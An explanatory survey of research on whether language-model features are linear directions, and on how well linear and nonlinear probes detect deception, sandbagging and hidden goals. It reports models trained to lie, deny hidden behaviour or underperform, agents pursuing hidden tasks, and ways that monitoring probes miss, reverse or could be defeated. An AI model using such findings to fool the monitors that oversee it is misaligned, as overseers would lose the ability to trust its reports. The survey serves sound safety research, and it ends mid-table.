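Deception could still come in kinds that the model represents differently, such as inventing a fact, leaving one out or flattering the user. If these lay around a circle, a probe trained on one kind, like the Monday detector, could miss kinds on the other side. Averaging over evenly spaced kinds wouldn't help within the plane of the circle, because their positions would cancel out. A general detector would need a component that all the kinds share, like the weekday cone's intensity direction, which shows that some day is present but not which one. If deception formed a similar cone, a linear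 probe could detect it, even if it couldn't identify the kind.

A model's belief that it is being tested is a better candidate for a curve, because a belief can be weak or strong, and Sarfati and colleagues have found curved representations of belief in at least one setting. If the representation of this belief is also curved, a probe trained to separate no suspicion from slight suspicion might fail to separate moderate suspicion from near certainty. Researchers could check by writing prompts with progressively stronger clues that the model is being tested and seeing whether the average activations at each level follow a curve. They can't predict the outcome from the results for numbers, and Sarfati and colleagues limit their conclusions to numerical tasks.

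## Which representations cannot be described as a sum of fixed directions?

Features that form circles or curves mostly just take up a few more dimensions than researchers expected. Other findings are more serious for anyone trying to identify features with fixed directions. In some networks, scaling a contribution changes its meaning. In others, a direction that marks true answers at the start of a conversation marks false ones by the end.

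### Position stored as size

A recurrent neural network reads one token at a time and stores all its information about earlier tokens in a single vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), one kind of recurrent network, to read up to nine random tokens and then repeat them in order. The networks had vectors of 48 to 1,024 numbers, and even the smallest network repeated 95 per cent of sequences perfectly.

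In the larger networks, each position had its own subspace, as the researchers expected. The smallest networks instead used the same direction for a token at every position and encoded the position in the size of the token's contribution.

Suppose the tokens A, B and C have perpendicular directions, and the network multiplies the first token it reads by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The sequence A, B, C becomes (1, 0.1, 0.01), while B, A, C becomes (0.1, 1, 0.01). To repeat a sequence, the network outputs the token with the largest entry, subtracts that token's contribution, and does the same with what remains. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the positions form layers that the network peels off one by one.

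An onion representation is still a sum of contributions, but it breaks the other half of additive linearity, which is that scaling a feature's contribution changes its intensity. Multiplying B's coefficient of 0.1 by ten moves B from second place to first rather than making it more intense.

No linear subspace isolates one position in this code. A linear probe w reads the vector as

1 × (w · first token) + 0.1 × (w · second token) + 0.01 × (w · third token).

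A linear readout w ignores the first token only if it has the same dot product with every token's direction, but then its output doesn't depend on the second token either. The same is true of a subspace, which is a set of such readouts. The argument is only approximate for the real networks, because different entries of the vector shrink at different rates, but linear probes failed there too. A standard nonlinear probe trained to decode every position at once also failed. The probes that worked removed one token at a time.

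Csordás and colleagues also edited the stored sequences and checked whether the networks repeated the edited version. For the linear edits, they searched for one subspace per position, or per pair of neighbouring tokens, and replaced its contents with those from another sequence. For the size-based edit, they subtracted the old token's vector and added the new one's, scaled to suit the position. The table shows how often each edit worked.

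| Numbers in the vector | Linear, one position | Linear, neighbouring pairs | Size-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The size-based edit also works in large networks that have linear subspaces, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion representation. The evidence for onion representations comes from the small networks, where the linear edits failed.

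A shortage of dimensions probably explains part of this. Giving every combination of token and position its own direction would take nearly 300 directions, and the small networks had 64 dimensions or fewer. But networks of the same size learned linear subspaces when they didn't receive their own outputs back as input. Without that feedback, a network has no input that identifies the layer it has just peeled off.

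### Do transformers do anything similar?

Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, but they suspected that similar codes could appear there, because a language model has to fit a very large number of features into a fairly small residual stream. However, a transformer can use attention to access earlier tokens, so it has less need to pack a whole sequence into one vector. An onion representation is also inconvenient for most purposes, because the network can only retrieve its contents in order.

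The nearest known parallel is in transformers that receive no explicit information about position. In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) found that attention outputs vary less for later tokens, so their variance indicates roughly where a token is. This pattern appears even with random weights, and it persisted in a trained model. The finding shows that position can affect the size of attention outputs, but not that a transformer stores several items in one vector and distinguishes them by size.

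*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) tested whether certain attention heads encode position in the size of their output. The correlation between position and output size was never stronger than 0.31, and the heads instead wrote position as a smooth two-dimensional curve. How position is represented may depend on the type of network. *Retrievit* (2026) found that state space models, a newer family of recurrent networks, arrange positions along a spiral, while transformers developed no such structure.

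Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, compared probes for concepts closer to safety (truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity) in seven language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes given only an activation's length did little better than chance. Rescaling every activation to the same length barely reduced the other probes' performance.

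This rules out a code based on overall length, but layer normalisation wouldn't erase an onion, because an onion depends on the relative sizes of the contributions. For example, the vectors (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) have the same length and are just as easy to tell apart after rescaling.

The length of an activation affects what a transformer computes. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) rotated the activations of a small model, Pythia-410M, or changed their length, moving them the same distance either way. Small rotations did up to 43 times as much damage to next-token prediction as equally large changes in length. But at a larger distance, changing the length cut accuracy on subject-verb agreement from 89.5 to 69.1 per cent, while rotation cut it only to 87.9. This is possibly because lengthening an activation increases its existing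 contents relative to what later layers add, so the result needn't mean that the model stores grammar in the length. The pattern was different in models with another kind of normalisation.

### Which feature goes with which?

A language model has to represent which features belong together, and a plain sum of directions can't do this. "A red cube and a blue ball" contains the same four features as "a blue cube and a red ball", so a sum would give both the same activation. The same is true of "the user is deceiving the model" and "the model is deceiving the user".

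In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) survey ways a network might bind features together and consider how each could mislead a search for fixed directions. They describe their arguments as conjectural.

A network could give each feature a different direction for each role. If x represents the deceiver and y the deceived, it could store Ax + By, where A and B are fixed matrices. This is still additive, but a feature such as "user" now has two directions, one for each role, and a sparse autoencoder would list them as unrelated entries. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features. A probe can easily learn only one of them. For example, a layer might use such a matrix to copy information about the previous token into the current one. A probe for toxic text could then learn the direction of the copy, which would predict toxicity well, but removing it might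 have little effect.

Multiplication is another option. In an outer product, the network multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. Let red and cube both be (1, 0), and blue and ball both be (0, 1). The products are then:

- red cube: (1, 0, 0, 0)
- red ball: (0, 1, 0, 0)
- blue cube: (0, 0, 1, 0)
- blue ball: (0, 0, 0, 1)

The two scenes now have different activations, (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). But the directions for red cube and red ball are perpendicular, so a probe that learned to tell red cubes from blue ones would give red and blue balls the same score. The number of directions also grows quickly, since 10,000 features make 100 million ordered pairs. Many pairs would be too rare for a sparse autoencoder to learn, and Wattenberg and Viégas use the term "dark matter" for what such methods miss. Evidence that real networks bind features this way is mixed.

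A network could also attach matching labels to things that belong together, much as a database uses ID numbers. Only the match matters, so the labels could be arbitrary and differ from text to text. In that case no direction would keep the same meaning across texts, so neither a probe nor a sparse autoencoder would find a pattern.

The labels in real models seem more orderly than that. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) gave Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B texts describing several properties of several people or objects. The models in effect numbered the entities and the relations in order of appearance and arranged the combinations in a grid. If a text says where each person was born and then where they live, the city where the second person lives is in the cell for entity 2 and relation 2. A weighted sum over two to five dimensions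 could recover both numbers almost perfectly.

Dai and colleagues also showed that the models use the grid. When they moved a city's activation across the grid, the model was most likely to answer with that city while the activation was in its original cell. Disturbing the grid's subspace reduced accuracy, while disturbing a random subspace had little or no effect.

These labels are linear, but each direction means something like "the second person mentioned", and that person changes from text to text. A probe can therefore read the label correctly without identifying the person.

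Models use more than order to find an answer. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of statements such as "Ann loves ale". They replaced the activation at the end of a question with one from a different list, chosen so that the model would give a different answer depending on whether it used the position in the list, the name in the question, or a direct pointer to the answer.

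With 20 statements, position decided the answer near the start and end of the list, but in the middle it explained only about 20 per cent of Gemma 2 2B's behaviour. An account combining all three mechanisms had 95 per cent agreement with the models' next-token probabilities. Earlier studies used short lists, where position alone works well, so they were unlikely to find the other two mechanisms.

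### Looking for directions in what a layer does

*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) still describes features as directions, but looks for them in vectors called centroids rather than in activations. Many networks use neurons that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. A layer of these neurons applies one linear rule as long as the same neurons are on, and the rule changes when a neuron switches on or off. The centroid summarises the current rule by giving the rate at which the sum of the layer's outputs changes with each input.

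The centroid describes how a layer treats an input, whereas the activation describes where the input lies. For example, suppose a layer has two inputs, x and y, and two neurons that compute x + y and x − y. At the input (2, 1) both neurons are on and their outputs add up to 2x, so the centroid is (2, 0). The same neurons are on at (4, 1), so the centroid is again (2, 0). At (1, 2) only the first neuron is on and the sum is x + y, so the centroid is (1, 1).

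Probing centroids instead of activations helps with the problem that probes can read information a model never uses. Walker and colleagues trained a network to identify types of garment in pictures, to which they had added colours that matched the garment type more or less closely. A linear probe on activations could read the colour even when it was irrelevant to the task, whereas a probe on centroids could read it only to the extent that it helped.

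Walker and colleagues also trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to tell likely from unlikely text, then used them to separate true statements from false ones. The centroid probes transferred better, which they interpret as evidence that centroids capture the act of producing a true statement. But those probes had learned plausibility, and a probe that confuses plausible statements with true ones would be a poor lie detector.

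The centroid account, which Lee and colleagues list among the counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis, is better seen as a rival proposal about where to look for directions, because finding a clearer direction among centroids doesn't show that activations aren't sums of fixed directions. Centroids also lose information. For example, a layer that copies its two inputs has the same centroid, (1, 1), as a layer that swaps them.

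### Directions that reverse during a conversation

Most probes are trained on short texts, but people use language models in long conversations. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether directions keep their meaning as a conversation continues. They wrote yes/no questions on basic science and other topics, with "yes" correct as often as "no". They then gave Gemma 3 27B each question with each answer, recorded the activation at the answer, and trained a linear probe to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one, then added up the differences. A negative total means the probe scored the wrong answers higher overall.

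In a warm-up experiment, Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was opposite day and that it should reverse its answers. After a few examples, the factuality probe's readings reversed, as did those of a similar probe for ethical answers. The model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99 to 12 per cent. The probe's direction might therefore have represented "the answer I should give now", which normally matches the factual answer. To rule this out, they retrained the factuality probe on data that included opposite-day examples, so that it had to identify true answers whether or not the model was reversing its answers.

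The researchers then replayed two conversations as though the model had taken part. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The retrained probe still worked on general questions, but it reversed factual and non-factual answers to questions about each conversation's topic. For instance, the researchers counted the model's denial of subjective experience as factual, but by the end of the conversation the probe scored the claim to have it as more factual.

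The model's answers also changed, with accuracy falling from 86 to 36 per cent on questions about consciousness and from 78 per cent to zero on questions about chakras. It still answered 95 per cent of general questions correctly after either conversation.

The role the model plays seems to matter more than the topic. In an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect. A conversation Gemma produced itself gave similar results to a replayed one.

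Reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little. Qwen3 14B reversed on opposite day for both factuality and ethics. Lampinen and colleagues couldn't run the longer conversations on it because it answered the consciousness questions no better than chance to begin with.

The study concludes that a reading in the "factual" range doesn't guarantee that a statement is true, because the same reading may mean something else later in the conversation. The same problem applies to sparse autoencoders, since researchers usually assume that a dictionary entry keeps its meaning throughout a text. The study used only a few conversations, chosen to be extreme. It also took its readings after the model had answered, so it doesn't show that this direction affects the model's answer.

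### Does a direction survive further training?

A direction can also move when developers train a model further. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested whether one direction separates reasoning from factual recall in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, using 200 maths problems and 200 trivia questions of roughly similar length. A classifier's AUROC is the chance that it scores a random example from one group above a random example from the other. A single direction reached an AUROC of 1.00 on examples left out of its training, as did a probe free to use all 1,024 dimensions.

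That direction may have little to do with reasoning, because a classifier given only the words in each question scored 0.99. Nabi therefore claims only that the direction separates these two sets of questions.

Nabi then examined a version of the model that had gone through reinforcement learning. A new direction again reached 1.00, but its cosine similarity with the old one averaged only 0.45 across layers and fell to 0.17 in the middle of the network.

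These figures don't show that the old direction stopped working. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so much of the old direction remained. Even within the original model, directions found by two different methods had cosines as low as about 0.73 with each other, yet both separated the questions almost perfectly. Nabi tested each direction only on its own version of the model. A developer who wants to keep using a probe after further training needs to test it on the new model.

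### Has the direction moved, or was there never one?

When a probe fails in a new setting, researchers can train a new one there. If the new probe works, the feature is still linear in that setting, but its direction has moved or reversed. If every new linear probe fails, even with plenty of examples, the feature is either nonlinear or the wrong one to look for. Linear probes for position in the small GRUs failed in this way. The failure in Gemma was milder because the old probe still separated the answers, but with its scores reversed.

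For a monitor, a reversal can be as harmful as having no direction at all, because the monitor doesn't detect it. Reversals are also easy to miss in an average. Suppose a probe separates true from false answers perfectly but has them backwards in a fraction p of conversations. If the scores are otherwise the same, its AUROC over all conversations is 1 − p. A probe that reverses in one conversation out of ten would still score 0.90, despite getting every answer in the reversed conversations wrong.

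Researchers can repair a direction that has moved if they can recognise the contexts in which it moves and train for them. This may not be enough, since in the opposite-day experiment, training for one kind of reversal didn't protect the probe against another.

### Can better-chosen features rescue linearity?

Defenders of linearity can account for many of these cases by describing the feature differently, as Nanda and colleagues did when they replaced "black" with "mine" in the Othello network. For Gemma, the direction might represent "fits the role I am playing", which would explain why readings follow the speaker in an argument but hardly change after a story.

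On this description, a linear probe cannot detect truth, just as it cannot detect the colour of an Othello disc, because each depends on the product of two other variables. For truth, the variables are whether an answer fits the role and whether the role calls for true answers on the topic. An answer is true when both hold or neither does.

Such a redescription is nearly always available. Even the onion representation becomes linear if each token's strength is the sum of weights for the positions where it occurs, with 1 for first place, 0.1 for second and 0.01 for third. A strength of 1.01 for A then means that A came first and third. The vector is now an ordinary sum of directions multiplied by strengths, but the digits of those strengths encode the order of the sequence, and reading it still takes a nonlinear procedure.

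Lee and colleagues deny that the weak form is a scientific hypothesis because, in the extreme case, one could pick any direction and define a feature as the distance along it.

Fitting a probe to data proves little for a similar reason. In 1,024 dimensions, a flat boundary can divide almost any 1,025 points into any two groups. Such a boundary could therefore have separated Nabi's 400 questions under any labelling. Only the tests on questions left out of training show that the division was real.

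The role account is a redescription, and it would be worth more if it predicted something new. It could be tested on a character who knowingly lies. If the direction tracks what the character says, the lies should score as "factual", and if it tracks what the character believes, they shouldn't. Researchers would have to commit to one version before seeing the results.

Even a successful redescription may not help a developer who needed the original feature. If "fits the role" turned out to be perfectly linear in every conversation, a developer who wanted to know whether the model was lying would still need some method other than this probe to find out which role the model was playing and whether that role required it to tell the truth.

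## Does detecting deception with probes depend on linearity?

A linear probe for deception only needs some weighted sum of the activations to separate deceptive responses from honest ones on the data where it is used. Such a sum can exist even if the model stores deception along several directions or on a curve. When researchers have investigated why a deception probe failed, they have often found that another linear probe works on the same data. The problem has more often been the training examples than the probe's linear form.

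### How researchers train and score a deception probe

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, built on the method, which works like this:

1. Collect about 200 short factual statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
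2. Give the model each statement twice as though the model had written it, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Record the activations at one middle layer for every token of the statement except the last five. The statement then stops at "The blue whale is the", so the activations can't reveal whether it turns out to be true.
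4. Fit a logistic regression, which learns a vector w and a constant b so that w · activation + b is high after the deceptive instruction and low after the honest one.
5. Run the probe on responses that the model writes itself in new situations, such as hiding insider trading from a manager, and average the score over the tokens of each response.

Suppose a probe gives three honest responses scores of −1.0, 0.2 and 0.5, and three deceptive ones scores of 0.4, 1.3 and 2.0. The deceptive response scores higher in eight of the nine honest-deceptive pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A monitor also needs a threshold for flagging responses. If it must not flag any of these honest responses, the threshold has to be above 0.5, and the monitor catches at most two of the three deceptive ones.

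Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999, and a recall (the share of deceptive responses the probe catches) of at least 96 per cent with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute. In *Did you lie?*, they found that the released code set the threshold using the pooled scores of individual tokens, instead of averaging over each response first as the published description said. Correcting this lowered recall on a set of role-playing scenarios from 96 to 73.2 per cent. The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs, because they don't depend on a threshold.

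A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is also high for a monitor that checks many responses. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, then out of a million responses, a monitor with 73 per cent recall will flag about 73 of the 100 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones.

### What the probe needs from the model

For the probe to work, deception must be linearly accessible in deployment data. If the probe only has to raise an alarm, it is enough for deception to be linearly separable in that data by a single threshold.

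A linear probe can detect deception even if the model doesn't store it as one direction. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and inventing a fact moves the activation to (1, 0), omitting a fact moves it to (0, 1), and honest responses stay at (0, 0). The model stores the two kinds of deception along perpendicular directions and has no representation of deception in general. A probe that adds the coordinates and uses a threshold of 0.5 detects both kinds. But a probe trained only on invented facts would probably learn to use only the first coordinate, and would then give omissions the same score as honest responses.

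The probe also has to read the right property. In the method above, the training label records which instruction the model received, and the researchers hope that this stands in for deceiving. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, worked out how often "received the deceptive instruction" and "gave a false answer" agree when a model answers for itself. If each instruction appears equally often and the deceptive one asks for a lie, then

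agreement = ½ [(1 − rate of lying when told to be honest) + rate of lying when told to deceive].

Llama 3.1 8B lied in 11.8 per cent of cases under one honest instruction and 68.8 per cent under the matching deceptive one, so its behaviour matched the instruction in 78.5 per cent of cases. Researchers could use the other 21.5 per cent to check whether a probe detects lying or the instruction to lie. If a model always obeys, the labels for lying and for the instruction are identical, and researchers can't use the data to check this. In a separate control, Jayabahu inserted responses that didn't answer the question, so none of them was a lie. Probes still distinguished which instruction the model had received.

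This kind of confusion may explain some false alarms. Natarajan and colleagues found that the standard probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. The probe also flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX from a model that was playing a Boeing spokesperson and had been told to protect the company's reputation. They suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

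### One probe or several?

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to see which training choices matter. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts accounted for 2.5 per cent and the layer for 2.7 per cent. On Llama 3.3 70B, the wording of the instructions accounted for 71.0 per cent.

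They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate data | 0.721 |
| Best deception type for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

A single better probe therefore gained 0.032, while matching probes to datasets gained 0.108. The larger gain is an upper bound, because the researchers chose each match after seeing the results. They also used artificial datasets for each of the 16 types of deception to test whether someone who knew the type in advance could choose a good probe. The matching probe beat the standard one in 12 cases but was among the three best probes in only eight. Knowing the type evidently helps, but people's categories of deception only partly match the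 distinctions inside the model.

Even the matched probes scored well below what linear probes can achieve on these datasets. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a linear probe on 80 per cent of a dataset and tested it on the rest, its AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A linear readout can therefore separate the examples in those datasets much better than the transferred probes did. It may not be detecting deception itself, however, because a probe trained and tested on the same scenarios can rely on clues that happen to accompany lies there.

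### Three explanations for a failed probe

If a linear probe for deception fails, training a new one can show whether the direction it used has moved. If the new probe also fails, the information may be absent or readable only by a nonlinear probe, and these two cases call for different responses.

| Explanation | Test on data from the new setting | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The information is absent | No probe of any kind beats guessing, even with plenty of training examples | Another layer, another point in the text or another method |
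| The information is present but not linearly readable | New linear probes fail and a nonlinear probe works | A nonlinear probe |
| The information is linearly readable along another direction | A new linear probe works | Better training data |

The absence of a deception signal is the hardest to establish, because a more flexible probe or a larger training set might still find one. A missing signal is a real possibility in lie detection, since a false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. Researchers often test detectors on models that they have trained to behave in some hidden way and to deny it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that they hold the beliefs they supposedly conceal. A model might have learned the denial as a reflex, in which case it would not be lying.

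Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models that mention the hidden behaviour in their written reasoning and then deny it in their answers. For the Goldowsky-Dill method, balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, fell from a median of 0.85 on ordinary prompted lies to 0.52 on these models, where guessing would score 0.5. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe's scores still carried some information about lying, but the threshold no longer separated the lies from the honest answers.

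Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got better results on seven models from that project and one of their own. They trained probes on a much larger and more varied collection of falsehoods and reached AUROCs from 0.904 to 0.997 on five of the eight models. The tests differed in several ways, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that much of the information was present in the models' activations.

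The exception was a model trained to underperform on maths questions, where the best type of probe scored only 0.63. When the researchers added an example of the model underperforming to the conversation, the score rose to 0.93. They suspect that the model didn't represent itself as having the hidden goal until it had seen the example. If so, a different kind of probe would not have helped, because the information was absent before the example was added.

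### Probes that point the wrong way

In several other studies, the original probe missed information that was linearly readable. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of truth, such as facts about the world, logic and events in fiction. A probe trained on one kind usually worked on the others, but AUROCs were only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. One was sycophantic lying, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the model was instructed to play a dishonest person, so a true statement defied the user's expectations.

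A single linear probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has truth directions ranging from some that work everywhere to some that work for only one kind. Their conclusion is about what a probe can read from the model, which can differ from how the model stores it. In the example with invented and omitted facts, a probe that adds the coordinates also works on both kinds, although the model stores them separately.

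Ying and colleagues predicted almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer to new data (R² = 0.98) by computing an adjusted cosine between it and a probe trained on that data. The adjusted cosine gives more weight to directions along which the new activations vary more, and amounts to the correlation between the two probes' scores. The ordinary cosine predicted transfer much less well (R² = 0.56). The two measures can differ widely. The vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3), for example, have an ordinary cosine of −0.8 and look nearly opposite. But if the data have a variance of 1 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second, the adjusted cosine is 0.91/1.09, or about 0.83, and the probes mostly agree. A large angle between two probes is therefore poor evidence that a feature has moved.

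Researchers can sometimes improve a probe for a new setting without any labelled examples from it. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on role-playing scenarios and tested it on two harder tasks. In one, the model reports to a manager after insider trading, and in the other it deliberately underperforms. They first found the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most. Linear probes trained on data from the new tasks worked well using only those directions, so the directions contained the information needed to detect deception.

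Next, they used labels from the new tasks to search for a few of these directions, while still fitting the probe's weights on the role-playing data alone. The search needed about 15 directions. Finally, they replaced the search with a language model. They gave it only training examples from the two extremes of each direction, and had it describe the contrast and rate how well that contrast would generalise. They kept the 19 highest-rated directions.

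| Directions the probe could use | Insider trading report | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen with labels from the new task | 0.929 | 0.832 |

Choosing directions by their descriptions closed 78 per cent of the gap on the first task and 25 per cent on the second. The directions that the original probe relied on most transferred no better than the full set. Yoo and Skapars suggest that those directions encode surface features of the role-playing data, while the ones that transfer represent a similar contrast more abstractly. They tested only one small model and one source of training data.

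A probe can also do much worse than guessing. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) studied a dataset in which a model falsely denies having hazardous knowledge. They added the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and read the activation at the model's prefilled answer. At the deeper of two layers in Mistral Small 24B, a linear probe trained on other kinds of lies had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset. A linear probe trained on half of the dataset scored 0.95 on the other half. The first probe's output still carried information, since reversing it would give an AUROC of 0.88.

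### The same activations, scored 0.006 and 1.000

Jayabahu built a case that shows exactly how a probe comes to point the wrong way. In a simple game, the system prompt tells the model a secret bit, for example that an access flag is 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter, and the letters that stand for 0 and 1 change on every trial, so a probe can't learn the answer from the next letter alone.

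| User | Secret bit | Answer the game prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe on conversations with allies, because the model is honest in those. The true answer and the prescribed answer are the same in every training example, so training a probe to detect the truth produces the same probe as training one to detect the prescribed answer. In conversations with rivals, the two answers are opposites, so a probe that scores 0.2 at detecting the truth must score 0.8 at detecting the prescribed answer.

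Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals in every trial. Over three training runs, a probe fitted on allies alone had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals, measured at the last layer. A probe fitted on allies and rivals together scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three runs, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

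The second probe can't have worked by combining the prescribed answer with the user's role. The truth is the exclusive-or of the two, which is out of a linear probe's reach for the same reason as the colour of a disc in the Othello network. Let a be the prescribed answer, and let r be 0 for an ally and 1 for a rival. The secret bit is 1 when exactly one of a and r is 1. A linear probe that had only these two variables to work with would compute αa + βr + c for some constants α, β and c:

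- The secret bit is 1 when (a, r) is (1, 0) or (0, 1). The scores are α + c and β + c, which add up to α + β + 2c.
- The secret bit is 0 when (a, r) is (0, 0) or (1, 1). The scores are c and α + β + c, which also add up to α + β + 2c.

Since the totals are equal, the scores in the first pair can't both be higher than both scores in the second. The activations must therefore contain something else that a weighted sum can detect, and the simplest candidate is the secret bit itself. Similarly, Gemma could still have a separate direction for the truth in the long conversations where its factuality readings reversed, if that probe was tracking what the model's role required.

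Probes trained on honest examples don't always invert. Two other models in the game learned to give rivals the same answer every time, and probes trained on their conversations with allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 at identifying the truth. Testing a probe on more honest examples can't show whether it will invert. For one version of the prompt given to Llama 3.1 8B, two probes classified new conversations with allies perfectly, but on the same set of trials with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

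The probe that scored 1.000 was trained on roughly 700 examples instead of 350. Jayabahu didn't compare probes trained on equal amounts of data, so some of the improvement could come from the extra examples. Those examples were also labelled lies, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying.

The other limit is that the prompt states the secret bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the prompt instead of something the model inferred. Jayabahu tested this with a version in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, a probe trained on both groups was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in deeper layers. When the prompt stated the bit, it was readable by layer 4, so the delay is evidence against simple copying. But no model reliably lied to rivals in this version, and three attempts to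 train one to do so with rewards failed.

### Do nonlinear probes work better?

If a model stored only the prescribed answer and the role, a nonlinear probe could recover the truth as a + r − 2ar, which equals 1 in exactly the right two cases. A quadratic probe can learn formulas like this because it uses products of pairs of coordinates as well as the coordinates themselves. A small neural network is more flexible still. An attention probe also learns which tokens to take seriously. In a simple version, where h is the activation at a token, it computes

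score = Σ weight(token) × (v · h), with weight(token) proportional to exp(q · h),

where q and v are learned vectors and the weights add up to 1.

Nonlinear probes have detected deception only modestly better than linear ones, and only in some cases. Moustafa and colleagues compared linear and quadratic probes on four datasets of lies. On Mistral Small 24B, the quadratic probe did slightly worse, scoring 0.42 against 0.47 when averaged over the datasets and two layers. On Gemma 2 27B, where they tested one layer, it did slightly better, averaging 0.56 against 0.50. Most of that gain came from the dataset about hazardous knowledge, where the score rose from 0.35 to 0.54, which is still close to guessing. Cooney and colleagues also tried small neural networks as probes, and their detectors still deteriorated on the models trained to lie.

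The largest comparison is by Hollinsworth and colleagues, who assembled about 163,000 conversations from 28 sources. Most can be labelled from the transcript alone, by checking whether the model contradicts something established earlier. They tested their probes on SHADE-Arena, where an AI agent works on an ordinary task and sometimes also pursues a hidden one. After each step, they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for a "yes" and a "no".

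Linear and nonlinear probes scored within 0.05 of each other on all the larger models except Kimi K3. On that model, a combination of linear probes scored 0.89, small networks using the same activations scored 0.94, and two more complex probes scored 0.98. The small networks' advantage over the linear probes comes from nonlinearity, since both had the same input. The two best probes also used many tokens and combined information across layers, so nonlinearity may not account for their further advantage.

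More training data helped on each of the three largest models, and the improvement had not levelled off at 153,000 examples. But adding variety doesn't always help. Cooney and colleagues retrained the Goldowsky-Dill probe with more varied instructions, and its median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Moustafa and colleagues found that a mixture of inventions, omissions and exaggerations was not the best training set for any of their test datasets. Training examples seem to help a linear probe when they separate the property of interest from whatever usually accompanies it, as the conversations with rivals did in Jayabahu's game.

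*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that even a nonlinear probe would fail if the pattern that decides when a model misbehaves were as hard to predict as a cryptographic function. The probe could fit its training examples perfectly but would do no better than guessing on new inputs. This is a worst case, and nonlinear probes may still help with simpler patterns. None of the comparisons above establishes how well a probe would work against a model that had learned to defeat it.

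### What Google found when it put probes into Gemini

Nonlinear probes had a clearer advantage in work at Google DeepMind. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are easier to label than deception because experts can usually judge them by reading them. The overall error in the table is a weighted average that gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. Except where stated, the probes were trained only on short inputs.

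| Detector | Overall error | Attacks missed in long inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 6.18% | 99.13% |
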